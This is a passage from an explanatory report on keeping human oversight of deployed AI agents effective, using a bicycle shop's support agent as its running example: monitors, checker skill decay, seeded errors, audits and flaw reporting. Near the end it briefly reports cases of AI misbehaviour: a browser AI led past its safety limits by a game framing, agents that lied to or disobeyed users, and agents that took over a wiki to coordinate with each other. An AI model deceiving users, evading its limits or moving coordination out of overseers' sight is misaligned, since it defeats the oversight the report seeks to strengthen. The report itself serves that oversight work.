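Shi and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between people and the models (0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). Perfect selection between the two models' answers would have reached 74.9% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for perfect selection between one model's answers and people's. A person can therefore be more useful to pair with a model than a second model would be, even if the person is less accurate than the second model.

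Ordinary code can also provide an independent check. A program that compares refund promises with payment records won't misread a sentence the way a model can, so shared errors are partly a reason to use simpler checks rather than more human reading. But someone has to recognise a failure before anyone can write a check for it. The judge's detection rate and Li's fixed examples also depend on people's labels. If the employee who labels those examples thinks everyone has 60 days, the shop will measure its judge against the wrong answer.

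Better monitors can therefore greatly reduce how many conversations people have to read, but the evidence doesn't support doing without people who can recognise a failure. Those people also get less practice at recognising failures when they read fewer conversations.

### Layers of supervision

Some software teams already divide the work this way. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners who use AI to write code. One said reviewing the code took three to four times as long as generating it. The teams responded by writing down their rules for the AI before it started, adding automatic tests that block code which breaks a rule, and saving people's attention for what remained. Stolze and Strässle call this layered supervision.

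The practitioners said the automatic layer could enforce a naming convention or detect duplicated code, but often could not judge whether a design suited its purpose or would be easy to maintain. One participant described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why." The researchers also surveyed 50 graduates of their institution. Only 13 used files of standing rules for their AI tools, and 23 wanted help with standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Five interviews and a survey of one school's graduates can't show how well the arrangement works, and the study did not measure how many faults got through.

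For the bicycle shop, the first layer might be a €100 limit on refunds that the agent cannot override. The second would include the test questions, the comparison with payment records and the automated judge. Staff would read the conversations the judge flags, a random sample of the rest, and any conversation about whether a part is safe to ride on.

Several layers of checking give much less protection if they all rely on the same source. If a programmer copies last year's returns policy into the agent's instructions, the test questions and the judge's instructions, all three will contain the same outdated 60-day limit, so the checks won't flag it. The employee who packs the parcels would notice the mistake if she saw one of the agent's conversations.

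## Measuring and maintaining the ability to catch errors

The bicycle shop relies on the employee who packs its parcels to recognise a wrong return period, but it has never tested whether she still can now that the agent answers the customers. The shop could mix a few conversations with known errors into the ones she reads and count how many she flags. Repeating the test every few months would show whether her ability is declining.

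In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) propose a way to plan around such tests. They model people who share a checking job with an automated tool and calculate how well those people would do the job if the tool stopped working.

### What d′ measures

Gan and Gan measure ability with d′, which combines a reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

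Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. The curve peaks at 0 and has a standard deviation of 1, so z(50%) = 0, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(5%) = −1.64.

Suppose the employee feels some level of suspicion about each conversation. Her suspicion of sound conversations follows one bell curve, and her suspicion of faulty ones follows another, further to the right. She flags any conversation for which her suspicion exceeds a threshold. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. If she raises her threshold, she flags a smaller share of both faulty and sound conversations, but d′ stays the same. The formula assumes that the two curves are equally wide.

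*EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Researchers planted errors in some of its assessments, and experts caught 44% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Their d′ was therefore −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13, compared with about 1.9 for the shop's employee. With the same d′ and a stricter false-alarm rate of 5%, the experts would have caught only about 30% of the errors.

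### Separating the person from the tool

Gan and Gan use the square of d′ because, in their model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add. A person with a d′ of 3 and a tool with a d′ of 4 would together have a d′ of 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. An organisation can therefore measure a tool's contribution by testing its reviewers on one set of cases without the tool and on a comparable set with it, then subtracting the first squared d′ from the second.

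In Gan and Gan's simulation, one organisation detects 50.0% of errors without its checker and 91.1% with it, with a false-alarm rate of 5% in both cases. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes errors from correct output, is 1.645 without the checker and 2.993 with it. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker contributes the difference, 6.25. People with no training for the task would have a squared d′ of 0.25. Subtracting this baseline from 2.71 leaves 2.46, which Gan and Gan call the staff's capability.

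Suppose the organisation wants its staff to detect 90% of errors without the checker, still at a 5% false-alarm rate. They need a d′ of z(90%) − z(5%) = 2.926. Its square is 8.56, and subtracting the baseline leaves a required capability of 8.31, about 3.4 times their current capability. The bicycle shop's employee, whose squared d′ is about 3.6, would also fall far short of the 90% target.

The organisation should also test the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker's squared d′ is 6.25 but adding it raises the reviewers' score by only 3, the reviewers are not getting its full benefit. They may notice the same errors as the checker, or accept its verdict when their own was better. Both seem likely, because people in the study by Shi and colleagues shared many of the models' errors and often followed wrong suggestions.

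### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

In the simulation, three organisations with different checkers each choose how much practice and training to pay for, trying to minimise the combined cost of that training and the errors they miss. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection with checker | When it first fails | One period later | Ten periods later |
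|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

When the best checker is working, staff with more skill would catch very few additional errors, so paying for practice is hardly worthwhile. The organisation stops the practice, and its staff lose most of their skill. If the checker then fails, the staff detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that untrained people would detect.

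These percentages come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has observed them in a real organisation. The model assumes that staff lose 15% of their capability each period unless practice or training replaces it, that the checker is not working 20% of the time, that everyone knows when it has failed, and that rebuilding starts as soon as it fails.

The result depends on people and the checker being partial substitutes. It may not hold if the tool makes expert judgment more valuable, for example by finding evidence that only an expert can interpret. In the model, a better checker always reduces the value of skill when the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Under a stricter limit on false alarms, a better checker can increase the value of skill, but only if it detects fewer than half the errors without expert help. The reserve also wouldn't shrink if skills hardly faded, and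 the evidence that skills fade is mixed.

Gan and Gan find that, over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Keeping enough skill to detect at least half of errors at any time would add about 15% to its costs. Gan and Gan don't conclude that organisations should avoid good checkers. The bicycle shop should probably accept a better judge, and decide separately how many missed errors it could tolerate in a month without one.

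### Retraining takes time

Gan and Gan show with simple arithmetic that retraining staff after the judge fails doesn't protect the shop's first few decisions. Suppose the staff need a capability of 1, lose 10% of their capability each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If they start with exactly 1, they have 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods. To still have 1 in the third, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

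The same arithmetic applies to the 90% target. Staff who detect 90% of errors when the checker fails would detect only about 81% three periods later. To stay at or above 90% throughout, they would have to start at about 96%.

The 10% loss is hypothetical, and the shop may need a smaller reserve than this. Training that has already begun may finish in time, an outside expert may arrive, or reading conversations without the judge may keep the staff in practice. A two-hour outage would hardly matter.

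### Planting errors

Reviewers' ordinary work rarely reveals their detection rate, since nobody knows how many failures they missed. A tester can estimate it by planting known errors, called seeded errors, among cases that someone has already verified. One of the shop's programmers could copy some real conversations, change "30 days" to "60 days" in a few, add a refund promise with no matching payment to others, and put the copies in the log that the employee reads. Customers never see the altered copies, and the programmer has to remove them afterwards so that they don't inflate the shop's count of failures.

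A precise test needs many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 when the test uses 100 faulty and 100 sound cases. If the employee scores 1.9, her true d′ could easily be from 1.4 to 2.4. Increasing the sound cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. A small decline from one quarter to the next would still be hard to detect.

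Airports have the most experience with this method. Software projects pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of passengers' bags, and the screener learns immediately whether a suspicious item was planted. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require such systems, but warns that the planted images sometimes look artificial.

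Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images measure a useful skill. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. A shop that used seeded errors should likewise expect its employee to do somewhat worse on real failures.

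About 100 planted images per screener allowed a rough comparison between screeners, if the images were hard enough. Decisions with consequences for a particular screener, such as compulsory retraining, required about 214 on average. Detection of planted images rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or perhaps because they had seen the same images before. The shop's programmer should therefore keep writing new errors. The study has no false-alarm rates, so the screeners' d′ can't be calculated from it.

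Planting errors may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched for rare letters among similar ones. They found 68.0% of the real targets in ordinary sessions and 75.6% in sessions that also contained planted targets, with no significant change in false alarms. The planted targets seem to have helped by making targets appear more common. However, a quarter of the displays in those sessions contained a planted target, compared with about 3% of bags at the airport.

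In another of the experiments, when every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other letter they were looking for. If the shop plants only wrong return periods, its employee may get better at spotting those but not dangerous advice about brakes. The shop also can't use planted errors to measure how well she detects a kind of failure that nobody there has thought of.

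The shop can test its automated judge in the same way. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had an AI reviewer check them against company accounts. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. A judge that seems weak may therefore only need access to more records, such as the shop's payments. If the judge later does worse on newly planted errors, the shop has found a failure that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

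### When someone misses a planted error

Skilled reviewers can still miss errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for working out what went wrong. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. To monitor well, people need access to the right information, and they have to notice the important parts and interpret them correctly.

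Suppose the employee doesn't notice a false promise of a refund. If the log doesn't show payments, she couldn't have known the promise was false, and a course won't help. If the payment record was on her screen but she didn't look at it, a clearer layout or a shorter reading session might help. If she saw no payment but assumed that refunds take a week to appear, she needs to learn how the shop's refunds work.

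She may also catch the error but be unable to act on it. Gaube and colleagues say that overseers need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a way to do so that is practical in the circumstances. They distinguish three jobs: overseeing individual outputs as they occur, overseeing the system over time, and checking that it meets legal and contractual obligations. A radiologist, a system designer and a compliance officer might divide these jobs at a hospital, but the same two people probably do all of them at the bicycle shop.

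The framework includes a template for recording who does what. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring example, they found that responsibility could fall between two overseers. Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether organisations using the template catch more errors.

### Letting people see the tool fail

Warning people that a tool can fail seems less effective than letting them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that reported and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training.

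In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. The two groups did about equally well the next time the aid missed a fault, apparently because the warned group had learned the same lesson from a single miss.

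The lesson did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. When the aid later gave one, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Some did so even after looking up all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by members of the same team, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did no more checking when the aid was silent. New staff at the bicycle shop should therefore see both a bad conversation that the judge missed and one that it explained wrongly.

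The analysis included only 23 students, who took the test right after training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. Manzey, who worked on this study, also wrote a 2010 review with Parasuraman, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two results are compatible if practice with failures makes people more alert to one kind of failure without removing their general tendency to trust the tool.

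A deployer could also teach its staff which tasks a model tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would trust GPT-3.5 with various questions, before and after teaching them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses (*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, 2025). Eighteen became better at predicting its failures. People without graduate training in computer science improved more than those with it.

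But they got worse in some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit. The participants also saw the same questions twice, and the study had no untaught comparison group. An earlier study had taught people the same descriptions and found that their answers with the model's help were no more accurate. People can know that a model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. A reviewer who only has to flag bad answers may still benefit, but the list of weaknesses will need updating whenever the model changes.

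### Explaining the work to an auditor

Seeded errors work well for a log of conversations, but less well for a large change to the shop's software that a coding agent wrote and a programmer approved. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether the people responsible for such work understand it. In the open-source AI projects they examined, reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026, even for code with no sign of AI use.

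The audits were designed for leading AI laboratories. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, studies it, and then calls the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. In perhaps 90 minutes, they have to explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way, and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. Someone in the group must be able to explain each important aspect, but no one person has to explain them all.

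The auditor grades the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals punished for a bad result, since people who fear blame will rehearse answers.

A small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the laboratory needs 90 audits for the same chance.

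Nobody has piloted the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that extending them beyond the leading laboratories may be difficult. Understanding a piece of work is also different from finding its errors. The two are probably related, though, since the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who hadn't learned a library's concepts did worse at debugging.

A shorter version might suit the shop. Before releasing a change to the refund code, the programmer who approved it could spend 15 minutes explaining it to a colleague without using AI. If the programmer can't say what happens when a customer returns only half an order, the team would delay the release. In a team of four, though, the colleague won't be very independent and will probably want the release to go ahead too.

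### Shifts at a reactor, landings in 90 days

Gan and Gan describe American rules that require nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots to stay in practice, rather than leaving this to each employer's judgment. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming work. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

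The reactor rules are closer to what a deployer needs, because they combine regular work with a test and a supervised return to duty. A pilot could make the required three landings and still have trouble navigating without the flight computer, as most of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested did. But even the reactor rules count hours on shift, which may pass without a fault. Gan and Gan suggest basing the amount of practice on whether people still meet a detection target. They cite no measurement of how much either the pilot or the reactor rules improve fault detection.

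When practice is recommended but not recorded, it is hard to tell how much of it happens. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. Recent practice does seem to matter. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, it predicted the quality of a manually flown approach better than total flying experience did.

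*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies that found airport screeners need both initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and keep a high detection rate.

How much unassisted practice people need when they work with AI is still guesswork. In a simulation, *The enrichment paradox* (2026) found that doing one-fifth of tasks without AI left people with 92% more capability than they had under the simulation's ordinary conditions, and doing one-tenth without it left them with 37% more. Those figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how skills fade. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that its participants had not developed robust ways of checking AI despite using it for a long time. It recommends alternating between assisted and unassisted work, but didn't test whether this helps.

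### What a small shop could afford

The bicycle shop can't run a simulator or employ an auditor, but it could turn off the agent for one morning a month and have the employee answer 25 customers herself. She would get practice, hear how customers react, and find out whether the off switch works. If each answer costs €4 of her time, the morning costs €100.

During the month, she also reads 100 random conversations mixed with 10 that contain planted errors. At €1 each, reading them costs €110, and a programmer might need an hour, say €50, to prepare the errors. This brings the whole programme to €260 a month. Ten planted errors are too few to measure her detection rate in a single month, but 120 over a year would be enough to estimate a rate of 60% to within about 9 percentage points.

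The programme isn't worth the money if it only catches wrong return periods. If the agent makes 10 such mistakes a month and each costs €20, perfect detection would save only €200 a month. The programme is much easier to justify if it concentrates on advice that could injure someone, such as whether worn brake pads are safe for another ride.

Few studies report their costs. Stringham and colleagues report that their study cost $390 in total, including $15 for each participant, which suggests that teaching staff about a model's failures can be cheap. But that sum almost certainly excludes the researchers' time, and they reused failure descriptions that another team had produced. For a small firm, preparing good examples may cost more than having staff study them.

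When the judge stops working, the shop can also ask the employee to flag more doubtful cases. With her d′ of 1.9, raising her false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would raise her detection rate from 60% to about 85%. If she read all 1,000 conversations in a month, she would catch eight or nine of the 10 failures instead of six, but she would also flag about 198 sound conversations instead of 50. Someone would have to recheck each of those, which is reasonable for a week but would become tiresome if it continued for a year.

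Pausing the agent is simpler. The shop has about 33 conversations a day, so answering them all by hand would cost roughly €130 a day. It could also pause only the risky part, with a person handling refunds and questions about brakes while the agent keeps giving opening hours. Gan and Gan note that an organisation that can safely stop or delay its service may need little or no reserve of checking skill. A firm with 100 times as many conversations would need about €13,000 a day to do the same, and probably wouldn't have the staff. Pausing also doesn't help if the judge fails silently, because nobody knows to pause.

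The shop could also pay an outside bicycle mechanic to spend an afternoon each quarter reading the agent's answers about brakes. The mechanic would probably judge them better than anyone at the shop, but wouldn't know the returns policy and might be unavailable on the day the judge fails. The shop should agree on a response time beforehand and test the mechanic with a few planted errors too. Until the mechanic can come, the employee who reads the log should have permission to switch off the agent without first finding a programmer.

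## How a failure report is made, and where it gets lost

Suppose the employee who reads the log sees that the agent has promised a customer 60 days to return brake pads, and she switches the agent off. That protects the shop's customers, but other firms that rent the same model may have the same problem. To help them, the shop has to send a flaw report. This is a notice that an AI system behaves in an unsafe or undesirable way, whether or not the behavior has caused harm.

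### What the shop should write down

The programmers should save the evidence before they repair anything, because the fault may disappear once they edit the agent's instructions or the provider changes the model. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked model developers and others who receive reports what they need in one. The table applies many of the answers to the shop.

| Item | The shop's entry | Use to the recipient |
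|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The full version name in the API's response | Another version may not have the fault |
| Access route | The API, through a cloud company | The fault may be on one company's servers |
| Country | The Netherlands | Different laws may apply |
| Time and request ID | November 3, 14:12, with the ID | Staff can find the request in their own logs |
| Input | The instructions, the policy page and the customer's message | Staff can send the same request |
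| Output | "You have 60 days to return the pads" | It shows the fault itself |
| Expected behaviour | 30 days, as on the policy page | An outsider wouldn't know the shop's rule |
| Steps to reproduce | The same request, sent 200 times, gave 14 wrong answers | Staff know how often to try |
| Effect | Four customers received the promise, and two returned pads late | It helps staff decide what to fix first |
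| Earlier disclosure | None | Staff know whether the fault is already public |

A report about a model is much weaker without the count of wrong answers, which is easy to leave out. Here the error rate is 14/200, or 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%. An engineer who tried the request once would have a 93% chance of seeing a correct answer, and one who tried it ten times would still have a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of seeing no wrong answers. Without the count, the engineer might then close the report as a mistake. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a system's outputs include how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

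The shop can file a report before it knows everything. A template by Sidhu and colleagues lets the reporter mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and add details in later reports under the same ID. This helps because the shop knows when it detected the false promise but can only guess when the first one occurred. The template also has one field for what the system did, without causal explanations, and another for suspected causes. The statement "The agent promised 60 days" therefore remains true even if the shop's search function turns out to have caused the error.

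### Where the shop could send it

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Four were forms run by model developers. Three, at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were for reporting vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The fourth, also at OpenAI, was for reporting content that breaks OpenAI's policies. A wrong return period is neither, so the shop would probably have to write to customer support or a general safety address.

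AI flaws fit badly into forms that security teams designed for software. When a model wrongly says "60 days", for example, an engineer can't find the line of code responsible and correct it. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if, among other conditions, a specific technical fix exists and is feasible. It classes most problems with a model's behaviour as behavioural flaws instead.

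The shop could also report the failure to an independent body. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University coordinates disclosure between people who find vulnerabilities and the companies affected. The AI Incident Database accepts reports about any company's system.

In conversations with researchers who look for AI flaws, Longpre and colleagues found that many did not know about the reporting options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that even fewer knew about bodies such as CERT/CC. They give no percentages. If specialists don't know where to report, a firm with four programmers is unlikely to know either.

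The forms also differ in length. OpenAI's vulnerability form has 7 fields, while the form for ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's collection of attacks on AI systems, has 53, of which 15 are compulsory. Even a long form can omit important details. Most of the reporting systems ask for the model's name but leave the version and access route to a free-text box, if they collect them at all. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, information that recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

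Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Anonymity protects the reporter but makes it harder to ask for missing details. Botmaker (2026), a platform where firms build chatbots, lets anyone report AI problems through a form without giving a name. Its staff review anonymous reports but can't reply to them directly. To report anonymously to the provider, the shop would have to omit one of the most useful details, the request ID, which lets the provider find the conversation but also identifies the shop's account.

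### One form for several recipients

A flaw in one model may affect other models or many products, but organisations that receive a report don't usually pass it on. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in all their forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched a reporting system, FLARE-AI, on July 1, 2026, to replace those forms with one.

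The shop's programmer would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops the report and directs the programmer to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. The false promise has cost the shop money but would hardly help an attacker, so the form would treat it as a real-world incident and skip the questions about attackers.

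The programmer must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. It also suggests recipients based on the model and the type of harm, and the programmer chooses among them or downloads the file. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

Longpre and colleagues developed the form with 49 experts from 32 organisations, who disagreed about how many questions it should ask. People who report flaws wanted few, and people who receive reports wanted many. The compromise was to show each reporter only the relevant questions. The experts included academics, developers, security coordinators and database staff, but Longpre and colleagues list no group of firms that only rent a model. They also leave to future work the flaws that spread through a supply chain, such as from a model's API to the products that depend on it. The form may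 therefore suit security researchers better than businesses that rent a model, such as a bicycle shop.

There is little evidence of uptake so far. At launch, Zhu and colleagues called the system a demo and said that only a few organisations received reports through it. One is CERT/CC, where experts will review each report and, if it warrants disclosure, contact the affected developers and the firms that build on their models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Neither the paper nor the launch announcement gives the number of reports filed, and Longpre and colleagues have yet to test whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

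### Why a deployer might stay silent

A deployer might decide not to report a failure even if the reporting form were perfect. None of these studies asked deployers why they don't report, so the evidence about their reasons is indirect.

Failures probably often go unreported because people doubt that the model caused them. A programmer who suspects the shop's own search function won't want to bother the provider. Some academics consulted about FLARE-AI objected to a question about whether training data or a system prompt had caused the flaw, because outsiders often can't find out. Longpre and colleagues report suggestions to make such questions optional and ask only for a best guess.

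The shop may also worry about its reputation and legal position. A written statement that its agent misled four customers could help one of them make a claim against it. A form's wording can add to this fear. FLARE-AI's designers changed a field's name from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle. The evidence includes a customer's message and order, and instructions the shop may not want competitors to see. The programmers can delete the customer's name, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers have recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. It would be safer to report the same question from an invented customer, provided the fault still occurs.

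Reporting misuse is riskier for the shop than reporting a wrong answer. If someone has used the agent to write scam messages, the shop has to tell the provider that prohibited material came from its own account, which the provider can then limit or close. A shop whose whole customer service depends on one model might prefer to block the scammer and not report the misuse.

Finally, people have less reason to report another failure if their last report achieved nothing. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), it is difficult for users to notify developers of flaws and even harder to get the flaws addressed.

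Not reporting a failure can also make financial sense for the shop. Suppose the report takes an hour of a programmer's time, which costs €50, and has a 10% chance of leading to a repair that saves the shop €200. The shop's expected benefit is €20, which is less than the report costs. If 5,000 other shops would each save the same amount, the expected benefit across all the shops is about €100,000, but the shop that pays for the report receives almost none of it. The shop can also protect itself more cheaply by having ordinary code insert the return period into every reply. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon and advised the FLARE-AI team, thinks many flaws have probably gone unreported.

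### What hospitals and airlines learned

Medicine has better measurements of under-reporting, because auditors can search patients' records for harm and check whether anyone reported it. In an audit of this kind published in 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed older patients. Hospital administrators said staff hadn't considered 62% of the events reportable, and hadn't reported another 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind. In a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir of 37 studies of side effects from medicines, the median rate of under-reporting was 94%.

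These rates don't apply to deployers, who deal with different failures and rules. But the inspector general's result suggests that the most common obstacle may be that employees don't recognise a failure as something to report, rather than fear or a badly designed form. For example, an employee who corrects a wrong return period and apologises to the customer may never think to report it.

Aviation's best-known reporting scheme began after a warning failed to reach the people who needed it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

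The US aviation regulator started a reporting scheme in 1975, and NASA took over the reports the next year because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The scheme collects reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. In the bicycle shop, a near miss would be a false promise that an employee corrected before the customer relied on it.

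Protection from punishment can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and promised not to punish them for what they reported. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control company, says the company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, but it let the company study hundreds of incidents it would otherwise have missed.

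According to Sidhu and colleagues, no near-miss reporting system for AI has been widely adopted. A provider could copy part of aviation's system by promising not to penalise deployers who report misuse in good faith. But it could not protect them from their customers' claims, so deployers might prefer to report to an independent body that removes names, as NASA does in aviation.

### What happens after the report arrives

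AI companies' published safety policies describe how the companies would like to handle reports, but not how long people who file them wait. Sidhu and colleagues examined the policies of 11 companies. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and eight described a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding certain faults. About half had a dedicated process for investigating incidents. OpenAI's policy mentioned a response plan but gave no operational details. The companies may do more internally than these documents show.

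Reports can lead to repairs, as users' detailed complaints did during Anthropic's server faults in 2025. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm LayerX found in web browsers with built-in AI. LayerX showed that the AI could be led past its safety limits by convincing it that it was playing a game, and says the browsers' makers have since fixed the problem. These cases can't show how many reports went unanswered. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

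A recipient can also have too many reports to read. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that a flood of minor reports would be a serious challenge for a system like FLARE-AI. Software security already has this problem. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, reports that Apple limited the number of open reports after unchecked AI-generated findings filled its review queue. The limit affected serious researchers too. According to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), a security firm said the new policy had delayed its reports of dozens of vulnerabilities.

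More accurate reports don't necessarily take less work to assess. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the reports sent to curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations that Stenberg maintains. One early AI-written report cited a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty in February 2026. Reports later became much more accurate, but their number stayed high, and many described ordinary bugs rather than security problems. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days to assess, and better ones take longer. At four hours each, 100 reports a day would occupy 50 people full time.

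The shop can help by testing the fault before reporting it, especially if an AI drafts the report. Recipients can help by grouping duplicates. Security researchers consulted about FLARE-AI suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings, because many reports will differ only in the wording of a prompt. For model failures, recipients should count the duplicates rather than discard them. A false 60-day promise reported by one shop might come from an old policy page, but the same complaint from 20 unrelated shops would point to the model.

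### What public databases can show

If the shop's report never leaves the customer-support queue, a public incident database probably won't contain it. An incident is usually an event in which an AI system has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone but mostly gathers cases from the news, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches reputable media. A wrong return period at a bicycle shop is unlikely to interest a journalist or anyone who submits cases.

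Such databases can't give a failure rate, but they are still useful for learning what can go wrong. A deployer can search them for failures in similar products and write tests for those failures, and researchers can look for kinds of harm that recur.

Database counts based on news coverage are even weaker evidence of how often deployers notice failures. Suppose deployers notice 10,000 failures in a year and report 1,000 of them to providers, and 10 reach the news. If deployers then become twice as good at noticing failures, the news might still cover only 10. The database count could also double because journalists became more interested, with no change in the failures or in anyone's ability to spot them.

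Collecting users' own posts avoids the dependence on journalists but not the other problems. Common Dreams, a news site, describes a study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience that collected thousands of cases from the social network X in which users said AI agents had lied to them or disobeyed them. Such cases became almost five times as frequent in about six months. The posts suggest that many users notice misbehaviour and will describe it publicly. The increase may reflect worse behaviour, more people using agents, or more people posting about them.

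Companies may know of incidents long before the public does. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. During that time, anyone relying on the public record would have wrongly concluded that nobody had noticed the failure.

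The count also depends on what is treated as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of the same model is one incident or many. If 20 shops using the same model each make the same false promise to 10 customers, the total could be 1, 20 or 200 incidents.

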